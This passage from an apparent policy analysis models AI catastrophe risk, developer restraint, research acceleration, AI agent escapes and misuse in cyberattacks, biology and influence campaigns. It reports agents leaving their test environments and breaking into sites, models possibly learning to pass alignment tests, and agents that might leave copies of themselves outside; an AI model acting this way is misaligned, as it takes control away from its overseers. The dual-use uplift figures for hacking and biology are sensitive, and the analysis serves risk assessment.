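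However, once everyone is dead, nobody suffers from the absence of people, so a value far below zero must be justified by something other than the welfare of those alive afterward. Someone who cares only about that welfare can consistently keep the value at zero.

The disagreement matters only under a responsive hazard, because assigning extinction a lower value leaves the slope of that value at zero. Even under a responsive hazard, the effect is moderate unless the value is extremely low. In the table, the acceptable risk falls by roughly half if extinction is valued as a future as bad as the present one is good, rather than at zero. Changing the value of life alters the acceptable risk by more than a factor of fifty.

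Growiec and Prettner suggest raising the discount rate to reflect extra aversion to extinction, but their own results show that this can make a planner more willing to accept extinction. Raising the rate from 1 to 3 percent increases the acceptable immediate risk from 0.22 to 0.28 percent and brings the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction forward from 613 years away to 196. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the value of the aftermath avoids this problem.

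### Do developers' choices drive the hazard?

Growiec and Prettner break the chance of doom into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it takes over (p2), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p3), and that an AI with good goals at first is not corrigible (p4). The total is

p(doom) = p1·p2·[p3 + (1 − p3)·p4].

If all four probabilities are one-half, the total is 19 percent. Halving the chance of initial misalignment lowers it only to 16 percent, because an AI that starts with good goals may still fail to correct them. Halving both p3 and p4 lowers it to 11 percent, and halving the chance of a takeover lowers it to 9 percent. These numbers are illustrative and not based on evidence, but the formula helps show where people disagree about who controls the hazard. Those who think the hazard follows from the spread of capability are mostly talking about p1, while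 those who think developers control it usually have the other three in mind.

Developers decide what to train, how long to test it and which decisions to hand over to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the prospect of AI improving itself, writes that "the labs could choose to stop." In 2026 they used some of that discretion. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

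The opposing argument is that a developer's restraint changes only who builds a dangerous system. Growiec and Prettner argue that someone would eventually take an unused opportunity for much faster growth, and that ending the race within one country would not stop other countries. The few people who make these decisions may also be unusually willing to gamble. Models that anyone can download further weaken developers' control. OpenAI's restraint was also brief, as it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

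A short delay still has some value if developers use it to fix what the tests found. More importantly, caution can be justified even if no one controls most of the hazard. In an example using the minimal model from the last section, the discount rate is 2 percent and the total hazard is 1 percent a year. The spread of capability accounts for nine-tenths of that hazard, and developers acting together could remove the other tenth. If the event kills everyone, society should give up as much as 3.4 percent of its yearly welfare for the developers' restraint. If the event permanently costs a fifth of welfare, the limit is 0.7 percent. If extinction counts as minus 1,000, the limit is 4.1 percent.

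These figures apply to developers as a group. A single developer among rivals is much closer to the fixed-hazard case.

### What faster research does to the hazard

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI development comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

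The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

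None of this measures the chance of losing control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

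The acceleration does make a pause more valuable if safety research doesn't speed up as well. Suppose dangerous systems were four years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles, they are two years away, and a one-year pause would give safety researchers 50% more time instead of 25%. Researchers would lose nothing if AI sped up their work equally, but it may not. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and much of safety research has no agreed way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

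The finding supports both sides of the argument about control. Anthropic chose to use AI in its research and could use less of it. But every rival also has a reason to use these tools, and a company that stopped using them would fall behind twice as fast.

### What incidents can show about a hazard rate

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, left the test environments meant to contain them. Moody (2026) counts three major cases, in which agents took unauthorized actions that included breaking into online sites. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, present such cases as part of a year that brought the world closer to the disaster they predict. Moody objects that calling the agents "rogue" attributes human qualities to them and obscures other important issues. The hazard estimate doesn't depend on whether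 agents have anything like a motive, because an agent that breaks into a website without intending harm has still left human control.

The hazard rate of a catastrophe is the rate of such escapes multiplied by the chance that an escape becomes catastrophic. The three cases are some evidence of the rate of escapes. If they were a full year's count and escapes happened at random at a steady rate, that rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 9 a year. Even this range is too narrow, because companies may not disclose every case. Moody reports that OpenAI apparently knew about one of the three for months before the public did.

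The three escapes provide almost no evidence about how likely an escape is to turn catastrophic. All three were harmless, but that would be unsurprising even if more than half of all escapes ended in disaster. To be confident that the chance was below 1 percent, researchers would need about 300 harmless cases in a row, all involving similar agents. By then, agents would have become much more capable, and the record might no longer apply.

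Incident counts also fall short because they measure the level of the hazard, while the case for restraint depends on its slope, or how much restraint would reduce the hazard. Researchers could estimate this by running the same agents with and without a safeguard and comparing how often they escape. If a company reports fewer incidents after slowing its training, the cause could be safer models, better containment or chance.

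Alignment tests could fill some of the gap, but Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the tests. A failed test is therefore better evidence than a pass. OpenAI learned of a problem when GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, but a later model could pass either because the problem is gone or because the model has become better at the test.

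### First stages or warnings?

Like the arrival of the jellyfish, an agent's escape could be the first stage of a greater harm. The agent might leave working copies of itself on outside computers or reveal methods that later agents can reuse. The 2026 cases could also lead to worse ones if people get used to harmless escapes and pay less attention as agents become more dangerous.

The more hopeful view is that incidents lower the hazard by prompting people to act. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed training after a wave of such incidents. In September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what has happened (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

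But a response can remove the warning and leave the danger in place. If developers train an agent until it stops misbehaving in their tests, they may have fixed its behaviour or merely hidden the fault. A developer who counts on a small disaster coming before a large one may also take more risks in the meantime, much as de Zeeuw and Zemel's planner pollutes more when protective equipment will be available later. Despite the slowdowns, METR still found research running at about twice its earlier speed in October.

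The evidence from 2026 fits the warning view better, because companies took specific steps after the escapes and nobody has shown that the escapes left a lasting capacity for harm. This judgement is tentative, covers only a few months, and does not justify letting agents escape. A deliberate test can give the same warning without the danger, as it did when OpenAI shelved its model.

### Which case fits which outcome

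Each row of the table below describes an outcome, and the last two columns give the policy before it occurs. The responsive column applies to governments or to developers acting together, and the fixed column applies to anyone whose restraint others would cancel out.

| Outcome | Value of preserved oversight and skills afterward | Responsive hazard | Fixed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | Case II: ambiguous, but caution is likely because the loss is so large | Case I: faster use |
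| Survival with no influence | Almost none, unless the AI later fails | Case II: caution if the loss is large | Close to Case I |
| Survival with reduced influence | Probably higher than now | Like Case IV, with a further reason for caution | Caution, as with a jump in pollution damage |
| Contained incident | Probably higher than now | A little more caution, or much more if it is a first stage | A little more caution |

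We inferred the assignments. Growiec and Prettner give extinction a value of zero, which determines the first row, but they do not ask what an extra unit of oversight would be worth to survivors. The claim that survivors would value it more is only a plausible guess, and it depends on the AI leaving them some room to act.

The evidence for choosing between the last two columns is even weaker. Developers showed in 2026 that they can change their behaviour, and this probably changes the hazard, but nobody has measured by how much. For extinction, even a small effect is enough to justify caution. Someone who favours faster use because they think disaster will come regardless has to believe that all developers together could barely change its probability.

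## Classify AI misuse

After most cyberattacks, a hospital restores its records and reopens, but another attack may come within the year. Most misuse of AI is similar, in that people do harm on purpose, others repair it, and someone tries again. The fishery faced a single event that changed it permanently, so its model needs adjusting to fit harm that can be repaired and recurs.

### Harms that recur

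In the minimal model of AI deployment, society enjoyed welfare of 100 a year, discounted the future at 2 percent and could gain g a year by moving fast. Suppose that each attack now costs L in total, after which life returns to normal. If fast deployment adds λ1 attacks a year, it is worthwhile when

g > λ1·L.

The background hazard no longer appears in the calculation, because a society that has recovered from last year's attack has as much to lose now as it did before it.

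An attack that cuts welfare by a fifth for three years does about 58 units of harm, while a permanent cut of the same size does 1,000. So one extra recoverable attack every six years does about as much expected harm as a 1 percent yearly chance of the permanent cut.

Recovery can also fail because attacks arrive too fast. The average number of attacks with unrepaired damage equals the number of attacks per month multiplied by the months each takes to repair. If each takes two months, one attack a month leaves an average of two unrepaired, and six a month leaves an average of 12. A society that never catches up has suffered a lasting loss of productivity, even though it could have recovered from any single attack.

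Supplies are also more valuable when attacks can recur. If each attack uses up an amount x of a stockpile s, the marginal value of the stock just after an attack is V1'(s − x), which is higher than V1'(s) whenever scarcity makes each unit worth more. It is then right to hold a larger stock even if nobody can change the hazard, unless people can immediately replace what they used at the old price.

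### What a cyberattack leaves behind

For cyberattacks, the stock includes patched software, offline backups and staff who can run a hospital using paper records. Most of it survives an attack and becomes more useful, as backups do when an attacker has encrypted the original files.

While a developer keeps a powerful model closed, defenders have a head start because they can use it to find flaws that attackers cannot yet find. This head start disappears once attackers have an equally good model, so their catching up is a stock collapse. Under a fixed hazard, the rule is to use the head start quickly by finding and fixing flaws, not by releasing the model. For example, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model helped discover 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and 948 ways for an intruder to gain greater control of a Linux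 computer.

Fixing security flaws carries a risk, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

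Researchers using AI found two flaws, about ten years old, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that on October 21, 2026, the American cybersecurity agency had seen no attacks using them. Five days later it listed them as under active attack and gave federal agencies until October 29 to fix their systems. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit while defence had not sped up. He thought the imbalance might be temporary, because AI could one day install fixes automatically. So far, AI has added flaws to the repair backlog faster, and it might later shorten the time needed to fix them.

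Researchers disagree about how bad this could get. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, describe growing worries about a "hackpocalypse", in which hackers using AI disable large parts of the internet. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that even a free release of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model in April, would have sped up ordinary incidents without creating a new kind of disaster. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. After the October incidents he largely kept this view but wrote that he was nervous about it. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step, since the Firefox attack works only on people who visit a website the attacker has set up.

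The record so far supports Lambert on the kind of harm, though it covers only a few weeks. It is less reassuring about the hazard rate. Google has observed criminal groups and state-backed hackers adopting systems of several AI agents, and Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports their use in real intrusions. A long failure of power and communications would be a different kind of harm, because it would also stop repairs. Only backups and skills that work without the grid would then gain value.

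### Who can change the hazard once models spread

A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

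So a closed developer controls the hazard only until open models catch up. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this delay for the research group Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on their index of hacking ability, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

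The gap can be shorter on general ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on December 3. But models only months apart can still differ greatly on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that in tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the earlier Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not manage the most difficult attacks.

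If closed developers slowed down, open developers would be delayed too if they keep up partly by learning from closed models, but would simply catch up if they advance independently. We can't tell from the gap between open and closed models which would happen.

Open developers can show restraint too, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the skill came from security material in its general training data and security tasks in its later training. Before the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. To measure the effect, it gave the model source code with a known flaw and a short hint, then counted how often the model took control of the program within three attempts.

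| Model | Attack tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It would make little difference to an attacker who can choose between targets. With two unrelated flaws to try, the released model would exploit at least one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the version Moonshot held back.

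An attacker who finds Moonshot's K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so removing material from K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the best score among freely available models by at most about five points. Someone could probably also retrain K3.1 Pro on that material. Moonshot alone could therefore have done little to change the hazard, although all the open developers together could have changed it more.

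Moonshot said it aimed to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, a narrower goal than making K3.1 Pro safe. It says that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at cyberattacks than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot adds that open models also help defenders, for example when they check old code that few people have examined for flaws. Under this principle, open models stay behind closed ones, so closed developers determine how fast the danger grows.

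### What a biological attack leaves behind

An engineered pandemic could come closer to causing collapse than any other misuse considered here. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh explains that very deadly diseases in nature often spread less well because their victims die or stop moving around. People who design a pathogen are not bound by that limit. But he adds that no existing disease combines the worst of every trait, and societies have survived terrible losses, such as the Black Death, which killed about one in three Europeans.

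If a catastrophe leaves survivors, whatever people saved beforehand becomes far more valuable. Early in 2020 many rich countries ran short of protective equipment and tests, which they could have bought cheaply the year before. How much the value rises depends on what was saved, however. A vaccine against one known virus may be useless against one designed to evade it. Leigh expects broad defences to hold their value better, such as sewage monitoring that can detect any unfamiliar pathogen and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

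The possibility that nobody survives, which would make stockpiles worthless, barely weakens the case for them. Suppose 99 of 100 engineered pandemics would leave survivors who valued a dose of medicine at ten times its present price, and one would leave nobody. On average, a dose would still be worth 9.9 times its present price. The same one-in-a-hundred chance affects the case for prevention much more. If each of the 99 causes a loss of 58, like the recoverable attack above, and the last destroys the whole future, worth 5,000, the average loss rises from 58 to about 107.

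We can learn little about such extremes from the historical record. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. One attack, in which a religious group contaminated salad bars in Oregon, caused 751 of the injuries. He concludes that attackers kept trying and that a lack of skill held them back, so the important question is how much of that skill AI supplies.

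### How far AI helps a would-be attacker

The most direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025 with some of their safety filters switched off.

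Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. It succeeded at growing cells 69 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the other group, and took about six days less. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

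The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people completed the central tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The result does make a very large benefit to novices from those models unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about later models, or about people with more training in biology or in using AI. The participants also received a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

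The results for work at a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice directing them. OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR note by one of the trial's senior authors.

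Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 novices lacked practical skill more than information. People who already have that skill may gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now run some biological design software by themselves, which makes the software usable by more people and lets experts test many more designs.

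Official assessments tend to be cautious. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, advises readers to assume that every leading model will eventually be able to give terrorists such help unless guardrails prevent it.

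Estimating a hazard rate from laboratory skill requires judging all the other steps of an attack. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, some with strong forecasting records and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology. They asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage, and how that estimate would change if a later trial with newer models found more success.

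| Share of AI users completing the central tasks | Median chance of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in success only slightly more than doubles the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than these tasks. But the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would add an expected loss of at least $4 billion in that year, enough to pay for a lot of prevention. These figures are judgements that include laboratory accidents, and in the first survey the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. The forecasters also expected slow progress, predicting that 11 percent of AI users would complete the tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2030.

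The same numbers can be used to decide whether a stockpile is worth keeping. At a 0.3 percent yearly chance, a dose that costs $1 a year to store is worth keeping if it would be worth more than about $330 in an outbreak. At 0.7 percent, the threshold is about $140. Both thresholds would be lower if the forecast included natural outbreaks.

People also keep more control over biological weapons than over hacking, even after AI models spread, because an attacker still needs physical materials. Leigh's measures include screening orders for custom DNA and tightening security at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. These controls do less against governments, which have their own laboratories. He stresses deterring governments from developing or using biological weapons.

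### What an influence campaign leaves behind

In an influence campaign, someone uses AI to spread false or misleading messages, often under false identities. The stock at risk is public trust in sources that deserve it. Trust is harder to classify than a backup, because the people running the campaign may aim to destroy that trust.

Suppose a campaign leaves a share k of the trust that people had built up. Less of each unit survives, but trust is now scarcer, so what remains is worth more. If γ again measures how fast the benefit of an extra unit shrinks, the campaign multiplies the value of a unit built beforehand by k^(1−γ). If the campaign destroys a fifth of the trust, this multiplier is 0.89 when γ is 0.5, 1 when γ is 1, and 1.25 when γ is 2.

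We guess that γ is low where people have many other reliable sources and high where everyone depends on one, such as the office that announces an election result. If so, building trust in that office would be worthwhile even if nobody could make campaigns less likely. The case for this is stronger if a campaign deceives people without damaging their trust in the office, because the office can then correct the lie.

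The evidence on the hazard is limited. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that, in experiments, AI can change people's beliefs as well as human writers can, but that its documented use for manipulation is not yet widespread. Writing persuasive messages takes much less ability than finding software flaws, and free models can already do it. So withholding one more model probably changes little, whereas social media companies can still limit how far the messages spread. However, those companies may profit from the traffic, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example.

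A disinformation campaign that does little damage itself can still be the first stage of a greater harm. If false rumours persuade people to refuse a vaccine, a later outbreak will be worse. Most of the harm then occurs during the outbreak, so counting the people the campaign misled would not measure it.

### Can preparation replace limits on release?

If nobody can recall an open model, it is natural to put most effort into coping with attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they believe powerful hacking tools can no longer be kept in friendly hands, so organisations need to prepare. The International AI Safety Report 2026 expects safeguards to fail sometimes and recommends building "societal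 resilience", the ability to absorb such shocks and recover, through stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. For households, Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, recommends basic supplies and better security as cheap precautions.

Most of this is worth doing at any hazard rate people find believable, and it also helps against natural disasters and ordinary crime. But it takes time, which limits on release can provide. Suppose defenders with access to a closed model need eight months, working at a steady rate, to fix the flaws it can find. If attackers had the same model from the first day, they would initially do damage of 10 a month, and this would fall in proportion to the number of flaws left. The table shows the total damage we calculated.

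| Defenders' head start | Total damage |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 4 months | 10 |
| 6.5 months | 1.4 |
| 8 months | 0 |

Shortening the head start from six and a half months to four makes the damage seven times as large, because attackers get the model while more flaws remain and have longer to exploit them. The British institute's finding of a narrower gap therefore matters, and The Decoder reports the institute's warning that defenders will have less time to prepare. If defenders do not use the head start, the damage is 40 whether attackers get the model now or in six months. Preparation and limits on release therefore each make the other more useful.

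Open release also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a large outbreak by 0.4 percentage points. If a company offers the model only as a closed service and withdraws it after six months, the model adds about 0.2 points of risk. If the company publishes the weights, the model adds about 4 points over ten years. Defenders of open release can fairly reply that a rival might publish an equally capable model six months later anyway, in which case the first release would be responsible for only 0.2 points. This is a strong argument against limiting only one company, but a weak one if the limits also cover its rivals.

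Preparation also does harm if developers release dangerous models more freely because they expect others to cope, just as planners allow more pollution when they expect people to have protective equipment. Only prevention helps against an attack that leaves no survivors, so the small chance of a catastrophic pandemic is a stronger reason to limit the release of biological abilities than the much larger number of ordinary cyberattacks is to limit the release of hacking abilities.

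### Which case fits each kind of misuse

| Misuse | Value of preserved defences afterward | Who can change the hazard | Policy beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that people can repair | Higher, except for a head start, which is lost | Closed developers for about half a year, then mainly software makers and users | Caution even at a fixed hazard, and quick use of the head start |
| Cyberattacks that outpace repair | Higher, if the defences work without the grid | The same groups | Like Case IV, with a further reason for caution |
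| Biological attack with survivors | Much higher for broad defences, perhaps zero for narrow ones | Developers, DNA suppliers and governments | Like Case IV, with a further reason for caution |
| Pandemic with no survivors | None | The same groups | Case II: ambiguous, but caution is likely because the loss is so large |
| Influence campaign | Higher where people depend on few sources, lower where they have many | Mainly social media companies and governments | Close to Case III, with caution where one source is vital |

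The second column is all inference, because no source here measures what a unit of defence is worth before and after an attack. The third column rests on better evidence for hacking, where several groups have measured the gap and Moonshot tested its own restraint. For biology, the claim that developers can change the hazard depends on later models giving more practical help than the 2025 models did. We are least certain about how we classified influence campaigns, because that depends on the value of γ for public trust, which we could only guess.
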